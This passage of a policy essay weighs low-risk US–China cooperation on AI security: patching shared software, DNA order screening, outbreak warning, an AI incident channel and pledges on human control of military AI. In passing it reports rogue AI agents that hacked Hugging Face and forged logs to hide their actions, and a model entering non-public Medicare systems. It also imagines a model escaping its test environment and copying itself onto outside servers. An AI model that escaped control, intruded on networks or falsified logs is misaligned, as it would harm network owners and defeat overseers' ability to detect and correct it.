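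Anthropic's record probably misses many fixes. It is updated in infrequent batches, and Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026) that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 confirmed patches at the end of November, which is higher than the record's figure but still only about one in eight of the disclosed flaws.

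Anthropic's new scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and not every report is useful. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from the service, judged six to be minor flaws, and had yet to assess nine. So at most 15 of the 34 (44%) were real, compared with 94% of the possible flaws that outside reviewers had checked. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two.

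Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the deadlines are shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month, someone else has a 14% chance of finding the flaw within 90 days and a 5% chance within 30. At 20% a month, these figures rise to 49% and 20%. But if maintainers cannot write a patch within 30 days, the shorter deadline reveals the flaw to attackers before users have any protection.

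### What rivals could share about flaws

American and Chinese companies use much of the same open-source software, so patching it protects both countries. Either country can find flaws, report them to maintainers and publish patches without consulting the other. Fist and colleagues propose a three-year American programme, "Operation Patchlight", that would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power.

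Cooperation would mainly add skilled reviewers, who are in short supply. Chinese and American engineers could check each other's patches. Neither side would have to trust a patch's author, because both could read the code before installing it, although a reviewer might miss a deliberately planted flaw. The two countries would be unwise to divide the search for flaws between them, because a rival responsible for half the programs could report the minor flaws and keep the most useful ones for its spies.

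A flaw-finding model is much riskier to share than a patch. A patch only fixes a flaw, but attackers can use the model as well as defenders, which puts it in the top row of Jervis's table. Fist and colleagues note that the US government restricted the use of Anthropic's Claude Fable after its release, and they think better-secured software might have prevented the restriction. In August they expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. On that forecast, the United States had about four months to strengthen its defences, and its lead helps only if users install the patches in time.

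Governments also want some flaws to stay unpatched, because their intelligence agencies use them to enter foreign computers. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a patch exists, so an American researcher who warns a Chinese company may also be informing the Chinese government. The United States has a formal process for deciding which of the flaws its agencies find should stay secret, so the software's maintainers may never hear about some of them.

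Keeping a software flaw secret can hurt the state that does it. In 2017 somebody published a tool that the US National Security Agency had built around a flaw in Windows. Hackers whom Washington later linked to North Korea used it in a worldwide attack that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many users hadn't installed it.

AI makes hoarding software flaws less attractive because it makes others more likely to find them. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month, a secret flaw has about an even chance of staying secret for 13 months. At 20% a month, this falls to three months. A state that relies heavily on the affected software would then usually do better to have the flaw patched, but one that uses it much less than its rival may still prefer to keep the secret.

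### Software that rules out whole classes of error

Patches remove flaws one at a time, and safer programming languages can remove many at once. A common cause of serious flaws is a program that reads or writes parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. In the language Rust, the compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects most code that could do this. Fist and colleagues want AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, with the most important libraries secured before 2030. They call this "The Great Refactor". (Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks, so people would still have to inspect those parts.)

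Formal verification can rule out more kinds of error. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, or must never do, and prove mathematically that the code complies. A small checking program then confirms each step of the proof. This work used to be very slow. Researchers took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

AI can do much of the proof-writing. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler describes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese system from 2025 in which a large model breaks a theorem into smaller goals, a much smaller model looks for proofs, and the proof language Lean checks the results. Both countries have models that can do this, so neither would give the other a new ability by publishing proofs about shared software.

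Proofs are particularly useful between rivals because the recipient can check them without trusting the sender. An engineer in Beijing can run a proof checker on an American proof, but still has to read what the proof covers. A proof that a program never misuses memory, for example, does not show that its password system is sound. It also covers only that program, so an attacker may still get in through the hardware, an unverified program on the same computer, or a careless employee.

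### Biological defence

Defence is harder in biology. According to Fist and colleagues, attacks are cheaper and faster than defences such as early detection and vaccines, and benefit more from AI. Attackers are mainly held back by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply. Defenders also need factories and physical equipment, which take longer to build. People still dispute how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon, and the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, but models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

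**Screening DNA orders.** Many laboratories buy DNA from specialised suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. An expert reviews any match before the supplier makes the DNA. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, suggests building an AI model into the production process so that it can stop work when it detects a toxin gene or an unusual combination.

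The main practical difficulty is false alarms. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are dangerous. A system that catches 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would leave experts with about 10,000 orders to review, only nine or ten of them dangerous. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut that to about 1,000. Better AI could therefore save experts a great deal of work even if it caught no more dangerous orders.

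A government can require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders, but it cannot stop a rejected customer from ordering abroad. Both the United States and China have large suppliers, so each would be safer if the other's suppliers screened too. The two governments could agree on and publish rules for which customers to check, how accurate the screening software must be on test orders, and when one supplier should warn another.

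Details of the orders that screening misses, or a list of little-known dangerous sequences, would help an attacker. Suppliers can use cryptography to compare an order with a secret list without revealing either. If China agreed to a standard and then failed to enforce it, the United States would be no more exposed to dangerous orders filled by Chinese suppliers than it is now. The main loss would be commercial, since some customers might switch to foreign suppliers that are faster or cheaper because they don't screen.

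Drexler goes much further in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*. He writes that even if an engineered pandemic could not be stopped once it had begun, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He concedes that intervention on this scale suggests dystopian possibilities. It would also require more access to foreign laboratories than either government is likely to allow. A common standard for suppliers does not require that access, though it gives less protection.

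**Finding outbreaks early.** Laboratories can read all the genetic material in wastewater or in samples from travellers and patients, and look for anything unfamiliar. Fist and colleagues recommend spending $80 million a year on an American early-warning system of this kind. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier means an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins.

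Each country can run its own AI system for detecting outbreaks and publish the methods. The countries then need to share only prompt news of an outbreak, including the pathogen's genetic sequence and where doctors found it. A government that reports first may suffer travel bans and lost trade, even if the disease began elsewhere. It can limit other losses by withholding patients' names and their full genetic records, which other countries don't need for a warning.

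**Faster countermeasures.** In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and American researchers designed a vaccine from it within days. Testing and production took much longer. Fist and colleagues want the United States to stockpile respirators, keep factories ready to make new medicines, promise in advance to buy antivirals that work against many viruses, and run large trials of air-cleaning technologies such as ultraviolet light.

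Respirators and clean air are clearly defensive because they work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. A vaccine against one pathogen is more ambiguous. A government that secretly immunised its soldiers against a rare disease might fear an attack or be preparing one. Publishing the vaccine and offering it to the rival would remove most of the suspicion. Rivals should not work together on research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to test a vaccine, because it would give both knowledge useful for a weapon.

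### Watching for AI-directed attacks by third parties

Criminals and other third parties threaten both governments, so Washington first looked for common ground on countering them. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report of 5 September 2026 published in The Jerusalem Post, cited an anonymous source who said the United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks. Washington had also suggested that American and Chinese AI laboratories "police themselves" and share information. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room to cooperate on such shared weaknesses despite accusations of AI theft.

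Two incidents made the subject more urgent. In July, nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, and forged logs to hide what they had done. That spring, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a message board for agents.

No single organisation sees a whole attack. Suppose criminals use a Chinese company's model, rent servers in a third country and attack an American hospital. The Chinese company can see the criminals' instructions to the model, the server company can see their traffic, and the hospital sees the damage. The Chinese company could close the criminals' account, but it may not recognise the attack until somebody tells it what happened to the hospital.

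Each laboratory can monitor its own customers and publish a general account of the attacks it stops. Each country can also protect likely targets. Nouri describes a model that learns the normal behaviour of a power grid and raises an alarm if it detects hidden software or unusual voltages. Engineers could safely publish the general design, but the trained model's owner should keep it private, because it would contain information about how that grid works and an attacker could use it to practise avoiding detection.

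Stopping a cross-border attack requires exchanging more specific information, such as which accounts and servers the attackers used and when. Even American companies don't yet do this on the necessary scale. Fist and colleagues want internet, cloud, financial and security companies to pool their data to follow an AI-directed campaign across thousands of targets, but the systems for this don't exist. A version that included Chinese companies would have to begin with a few serious cases, such as attacks on hospitals.

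Downloadable models limit what such monitoring can achieve. Criminals who run Kimi on their own computers have no account for Moonshot to close. Internet companies and victims may still notice an attack, but only after it has begun.

A harder problem is that the attackers may work for the rival. If American officials send Beijing evidence about a hacking group that turns out to belong to a Chinese intelligence agency, they have told the agency how they detected it. Suppose the United States gains 1 from sharing the evidence if the attackers are criminals and loses 4 if they work for the rival. Sharing is then worthwhile on average only if the officials are more than 80% sure that the attackers are criminals. Beijing faces the same problem with American hackers. Each government also has to guard against requests in which the other labels a dissident a cybercriminal.

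Cooperating against rogue AI agents is easier, since neither government wants them. Evidence about them reveals less about a state's methods if it comes from the company whose model went rogue. A government could still pass off one of its own operations as a rogue agent, so officials would need to check the company's account before they shared anything sensitive in return.

### Which applications come close to zero regret

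The table shows what a state could lose by cooperating with a hostile rival on each application. The ratings are rough and apply to a state that doesn't relax its other defences.

| Joint work | Main possible loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Patches and proofs for shared open-source software | Some staff time, or a planted flaw that reviewers miss | Near zero |
| Common standards for screening DNA orders | Some sales to suppliers that don't screen | Near zero |
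| Early warning of outbreaks | Travel bans and lost trade for the country that reports first | Low |
| Evidence about cybercriminals | The rival's hackers learn how to avoid detection | Low to high, depending on the case |
| Exchanging unpatched flaws | The rival attacks before users have a patch | High |
| Sharing flaw-finding models | The rival finds new ways to attack | High |
| Helping a rival build missile defences | The rival becomes able to attack with less fear of retaliation | High |

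Intelligence agencies might object to the low rating for patches, because a patch can close their way into a rival's computers. But a state that patched the same software alone would lose the same access, so cooperation causes the loss only if the state would otherwise have kept the flaw secret. Each government should therefore stay free to decide which of its own discoveries to contribute.

Joint patching adds less than it seems to, because each country can already patch shared software alone and benefit from the other's published work. More money for maintainers would probably do more good than a diplomatic agreement. DNA screening is a better subject for negotiation, because neither government can make the other's suppliers check their customers.

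## Incident channels and pledges on military AI

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel through which either can alert the other to a serious AI incident. To warn each other about an AI-directed attack, officials need to know whom to contact and whether anyone will answer. Two months later, according to the American account, the two countries' leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Both measures require little of either state, so they look like good candidates for zero-regret steps.

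### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. MacCarthy and Schonander call that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. At the meeting, the Americans objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

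Camp and Bachman describe the results as modest. The most concrete one came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that helped run it survived the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

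Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*), though Lim and Kok note that the two leaders did not formalise it then. Expectations for the first session were low. One consultant thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

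From September onwards, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had discussed.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | The dialogue now exists. Washington has proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. | The two sides "held dialogues on AI-related issues". |
| Washington, 24–26 September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. | The same dialogue and channel, under the name "AI", with the next exchange in November. |
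| Shenzhen, 19 November | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. | Xi called for coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. Nothing on military decisions. |

The one line on New York comes from Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, lead the new talks, whereas diplomats and security officials led those in Geneva. AI is now discussed at meetings that senior officials already hold regularly, and New York was the eighth round. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and neither man runs a cyber-defence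 agency or an army. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the alert proposal, which removes one likely cause of a breakdown.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the September statements side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. An incident channel can work without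 resolving this disagreement, because it needs only two parties and makes no rules for anyone else.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange testing practices. China's account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, records Trump listing "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation, but as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out, it describes no specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, does not mention AI, so they missed an obvious chance to repeat the Lima pledge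 and add Russia to it.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and China's account of the summit gives no sign of a separate meeting. The governments may count the summit as the exchange, their officials may have met quietly, or they may have missed the deadline.

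### How an incident channel would work

The governments have publicly agreed that the channel will connect the two of them and cover AI incidents. EconoTimes notes that they have not publicly said what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what should follow an alert. They also have not said what a message should contain or how the receiver would know it is genuine. Officials may have agreed on some of this in private.

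Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what triggers an alert. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and of threats to national security, and two events in 2026 show how much the wording matters. In June an OpenAI model, during an internal exercise, entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July nearly 700 rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Washington would probably not have had to tell Beijing about either event under a rule that covered only threats to the other country's national security. A rule that covered any AI system acting outside its developer's control on somebody else's network would have required it to report both, and so to admit two embarrassing failures that did China no obvious harm.

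Two grades of message could ease this problem. A government would send an urgent alert when an AI system is attacking the other country's networks or seems about to. It would send a routine notice, perhaps a week later, about failures that its own companies had already contained. The routine notices would be useful mainly for keeping the channel in regular use.

Choosing who should send an alert is hard because a developer usually learns of an escape before its government does, yet companies have no announced part in the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that this was a key missing element. A company would have to warn a national office, which would then warn its foreign counterpart, and each step takes time. Allowing duty officers to send alerts at night without waking a minister for approval will save hours.

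The receiver also has to know that the message is genuine. A voice on the telephone is poor evidence, because AI can imitate a minister's voice. Officials could instead exchange cryptographic keys in person and sign every message, much as a chip signs an attestation report. A signature would confirm who sent an alert, but not that the alert is true.

A useful alert would describe what happened and when, which internet addresses the attack is coming from, how engineers can recognise it, and what the sender is doing to stop it. It would also state whether the government ordered the attack and when the next message will come. The sender would leave out model weights, training methods and any unpatched flaws in its own networks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, likewise thinks cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. An alert should never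 include software for the receiver to run, since a dishonest sender could hide an attack in it.

The receiver then acknowledges the message, warns the companies that run its networks, and checks the details against what those companies can see. It asks questions before retaliating. It should not promise to delay retaliation for long, because an attacker could exploit the delay.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could be the first US–China mechanism aimed specifically at AI crises. He thinks the two sides can set it up without first trusting each other's strategy, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

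### A model that attacks both countries

Suppose an unreleased American model escapes its test environment. It copies itself onto rented servers in a third country and starts breaking into power companies in both the United States and China. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to an American company's model, and their superiors have to decide whether the US government ordered it.

Scholars in China have worried that governments could mistake AI incidents for deliberate escalation. A contributor to a Tsinghua CISS publication warns that this could easily happen with AI-enabled cyber incidents in a climate of deep mistrust. An expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* says the same of AI malfunctions, and lists incident communication among the narrow subjects on which China and the United States could realistically cooperate.

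Some invented numbers show how an alert would help. Before hearing anything, Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80% of genuine accidents. They also expect it to send a false alert as cover for 40% of deliberate attacks. If an alert arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

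So even an alert from a government that often lies is worth having. But if no alert arrives, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack rises, by the same reasoning, from 30% to 56%. Without a channel, silence would not have changed the estimate.

This is a drawback of the channel, and it hurts an honest government that doesn't yet know what has happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs to hide their work, so a government could quite plausibly be unaware. If Chinese officials understood that Washington would notice only half of such accidents in time, silence would raise their estimate to just 34%, though an alert would also lower it less, to 26%. A better remedy is to let the victim speak first. Beijing could send an enquiry with the addresses it has traced, and Washington could reply within minutes that it did not order the attack and is looking for the cause.

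Beijing would learn from the alert that an American company has a model capable of such an attack and failed to contain it. Chinese engineers would soon have worked out much of that from the attack itself, so sending the alert probably gives away little extra. Describing the software flaw that the model used to get in is riskier, because Chinese hackers could use it against any American power companies that haven't patched it. Washington could send the attacking addresses at once and describe the flaw as soon as a patch exists, though this would leave Chinese companies exposed a little longer.

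A hostile government could also use the channel to deceive. It could attack on purpose, claim that one of its models had escaped, and delay its victim's response by a day. It could invent an incident to see which networks the other side disconnects and how fast. Or it could add harmless servers to the list of attacking addresses, so that the other side would cut off its own hospitals or banks if it blocked the whole list.

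The receiver can limit these losses by treating every alert as a claim to investigate. It can check the addresses before blocking them, ask for the company's records, and watch what happens after the sender says it has shut the model down. If the attack continues, the sender's account was false or it has lost control more badly than it admits. If the attack stops, a lying sender has at least had to give up the operation. These precautions make the incident channel a low-regret step but not a zero-regret one, because a false alert can still waste a day and an honest government's silence can still count against it.

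### Lines that worked and lines that nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. The link carried text rather than speech, so that officials could translate messages more accurately and think before answering. Each side used its embassy to deliver the coding tapes that the other needed to read its messages. The tapes also made forgery very difficult. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages of literature.

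The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, American aircraft took off from a carrier in the eastern Mediterranean to help it. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. A government sending an AI alert would have to do much the same, explaining a frightening event before the other side reaches its own conclusion.

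The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 worked at a lower level, between the American and Soviet navies. Their warships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at each other's ships. Each navy sent its complaints to the other through its attachés, and officers from both met every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became rarer. The agreement did not limit either fleet, and because the two navies dealt with each other directly, it kept working when relations between the governments were bad.

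The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, made alerts between the two governments routine. Their staff worked day and night, exchanging thousands of standard notices about missile launches and treaty inspections in a busy year. In 2013 the two governments decided to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, which is probably the nearest precedent for an AI channel. Three years later the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived promptly, but Russia kept denying that it had done anything, which shows that a channel can deliver a warning reliably without changing what the other side wants.

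The American experience with China has been worse. The two countries' leaders have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. American diplomats called for hours, but no Chinese official would talk to them. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry refused the call and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

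The equipment was not at fault in these cases. Chinese officials in a crisis generally wait for the leadership to decide on a position before they speak to foreigners, and in 2023 refusing to speak was also a form of protest. American officials say they have often heard an older objection from Chinese colleagues, that a crisis line is like a seat belt for a speeding driver. The objection is that the line makes patrols near China's coast less dangerous for the Americans, who then have less reason to stay away. This is the risk compensation argument again, and it has some merit.

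The lines that worked carried a lot of routine traffic. Operators who exchange test messages every hour, or launch notices every week, know what a normal message looks like and whom to ask about a strange one. If officials use a line only in a crisis, they first test it when a failure would do the most harm. The working lines also delivered messages to people who could receive them without taking a political position. A duty officer can log a written notice without making the political gesture that a Chinese minister makes by taking an American call. The AI channel should therefore carry text to a permanently staffed office, so that the facts arrive even if no senior official wants to talk.

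The governments deserve some of the credit for what hotlines have achieved. Washington and Moscow built theirs because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and they might have found a way to talk in 1967 without it. The United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI. But an AI channel avoids part of China's old objection. American ships sail near China's coast and Chinese ships rarely sail near America's, so a line for accidents at sea mostly helps the United States. AI accidents could start in either country, and as long as American companies have the stronger models, Beijing may well expect to receive more warnings than it sends.

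The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, took the emphasis on working-level contacts as a sign that both sides wanted stability to depend less on the two presidents. The military line and the civilian AI channel will need a clear boundary between them. If a runaway model enters a military network, officers and the civilian office could each send an account through their own channel, and a nervous receiver would notice every difference.

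### Promises to keep people in charge of weapons

The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and advise a president to launch. A president with a few minutes to respond to a machine-generated warning would still formally be in control. A Tsinghua CISS contributor considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, partly because AI may bring benefits there, and suggests that the two sides look for red lines both can accept. Human control of the launch decision is the easiest one to agree on, since no leader has an obvious reason to give it up.

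The Shenzhen pledge is broader and much less clear. Its only public source on the American side is Bessent, who described it on television the next day and changed his wording as he spoke. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would rule out existing weapons, such as the guns on many warships that can track and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves once the crew has switched them on, because a person would be too slow. So the leaders probably meant the second version, which would allow an autonomous drone to attack a single truck.

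"Involved" is also a weak word. If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 3.6 seconds for each and is hardly in control of the decisions, despite being involved in every one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Beijing has not publicly described it as a pledge about weapons. Xi made general statements about human control in September, according to Xinhua, and again in Shenzhen. These are compatible with what Bessent said, but China could also deny having agreed to anything beyond them.

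Nobody can check either pledge at present. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to switch between the two with a change of software, so an inspection would show only how the drone was set at the time. Proof that an officer pressed a button would not show that the officer had thought about it, and no state will let its rival watch a command post in wartime. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to order nuclear retaliation if its leaders were dead. It entered service in the mid-1980s, but the public in the West learned of it only in 1993. By most accounts, people in a bunker still had to make the final decision, but foreign governments had no way to confirm that.

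The value of a promise that nobody can check depends on what each state wants. In this invented example, a state chooses between keeping people in charge of certain weapons and automating them. Automation is faster but causes accidents. The numbers are the state's payoffs.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps people in charge | 0 | −12 |
| State automates | −2 | −8 |

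Here the state prefers to keep people in charge if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its rival will do the same. A pledge that raises its confidence from 60% to 70% would therefore change its decision. If the military advantage of automating when its rival does not made that outcome worth +2 instead of −2, the state would do better to automate regardless of what its rival does, and an unverified pledge would not change its decision.

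Even in the first case, a promise alone is weak evidence, because a state that means to automate would still want its rival to hold back (−2 is better than −8) and so would make the same promise. The promise becomes more believable when a government also takes steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing the rule, writing it into law and training officers to follow it. The United States has said since 2022 that a human will take part in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. If somebody proposes to break that rule, officers and officials can object, and some of them might disclose the proposal. The pledge therefore has some force at home even when the rival cannot see whether it is being kept.

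The nuclear pledge comes very close to zero regret. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch a few minutes sooner, and it could lose everything through a false alarm, so it would want to keep people in charge even if its rival did not. The narrow version of the Shenzhen pledge is nearly as safe, because armies plan major operations for days or weeks and a human decision adds little delay. But a state that promised to keep a person in every decision might badly regret keeping its word, because in a fight between large numbers of drones, the side that waited for human approval could lose to a side that had secretly stopped waiting.

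Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could publish the same sentence about military AI in English and Chinese, as they nearly did for the incident channel in September. The shared pledge would be no easier to verify, but each government would know what the other believes it has promised.

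## Whether small steps lead to larger coordination

Drexler values small steps, such as an incident channel or a pledge about military AI, mainly because states could build on them. Neither of these steps slows a race. International relations theorists have suggested several ways a small step might lead to a larger one. Some require the two sides to trust each other, or to learn to, while others work between states that expect the worst of each other.

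### Dealings that repeat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1984 that selfish players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again. He had run tournaments in which computer programs played the game repeatedly, and a very simple program called tit-for-tat won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move.

Cooperation survives because a player that betrays its partner loses their future dealings. Let T be the payoff from betraying a rival that cooperates, R the payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when neither does. Against a rival that never cooperates again after a betrayal, keeping faith pays if

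$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

where δ is the weight a player puts on the next round, including the chance that there will be one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, represent their opponents' view of the AI race with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 for T, R and P. On those numbers, even a state that accepts the case for racing should cooperate if the next round matters at least half as much to it as the present one.

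Zero-regret steps can work even if neither side believes in the other's good intentions. If a government sends false alerts through an incident channel, for example, others will soon stop acting on its true ones.

Spy satellites in the Cold War are a good example of informal restraint leading to formal agreement. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but neither side attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) describes this restraint as beginning with tit-for-tat. American officials said publicly that they did not intend to destroy Soviet satellites, even if they could. Treaties in 1967 and 1972 later made the restraint legally binding.

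Both sides used their satellites every day and expected to go on needing them. But a state that thinks it is about to win an AI race may not expect the loser to be able to punish it, so δ, the weight it gives to future dealings, falls towards zero. Repeated dealings could therefore keep states honest in their communications for years and still fail in the last few months of the race, when the temptation to deceive is greatest.

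### Concessions that invite a return

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in a 1962 book that one side begin with a series of concessions, announcing each in advance. He called the strategy GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step had to be small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince the rival that something had changed. If the rival responded, the next step could be bigger.

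GRIT requires more patience than tit-for-tat, because the initiating state takes several steps even if the first gets no response. Under a third strategy, conditional reciprocity, which is stricter than both, the state names the response it wants and takes no further steps until it gets it. Washington and Moscow tried versions of all three.

| First step | Reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev cuts Soviet forces by more than two million, 1953–61 | The Eisenhower administration calls the cuts propaganda | Khrushchev abandons the latest cuts in 1961 |
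| The Soviet Union halts nuclear tests, March 1958 | The United States halts its own in November | Talks on a complete ban fail, and both resume testing in 1961 |
| Kennedy halts atmospheric tests, June 1963 | The Soviet Union pauses its tests | The two sides sign a limited test ban in August |
| Both governments declare against nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | The declarations are identical | The Outer Space Treaty makes them binding in 1967 |
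| The Soviet Union halts tests of anti-satellite weapons, 1983 | The Reagan administration tests one in 1985, then Congress stops the money | Congress keeps up its restrictions until 1995 |
| Bush withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Gorbachev follows in October | Thousands of weapons go home without a treaty |

Bunn and Holloway conclude that conditional reciprocity worked best. They also cite quantitative studies in which GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single gesture without a request could not overcome the other government's bureaucratic inertia. This suggests that a government taking a cooperative step on AI should say what it wants in return. For example, if Washington published a technical account of an American model's escape, it could ask Beijing for a similar account of a Chinese model's escape.

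Circumstances also helped the successful steps. Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba, and in 1991 the Cold War was ending. After Kennedy's death, private talks continued, and the two governments froze their military budgets, cut actual or planned production of bomb material, and withdrew some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. This cooperation lasted until Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam grew.

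Another weakness of GRIT is that good behaviour on small matters may not continue on large ones. Bidgood, an arms control researcher, cites this objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who notes that the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise. A rival that reciprocates every small concession may only be waiting for one worth exploiting.

### Why a free step proves nothing

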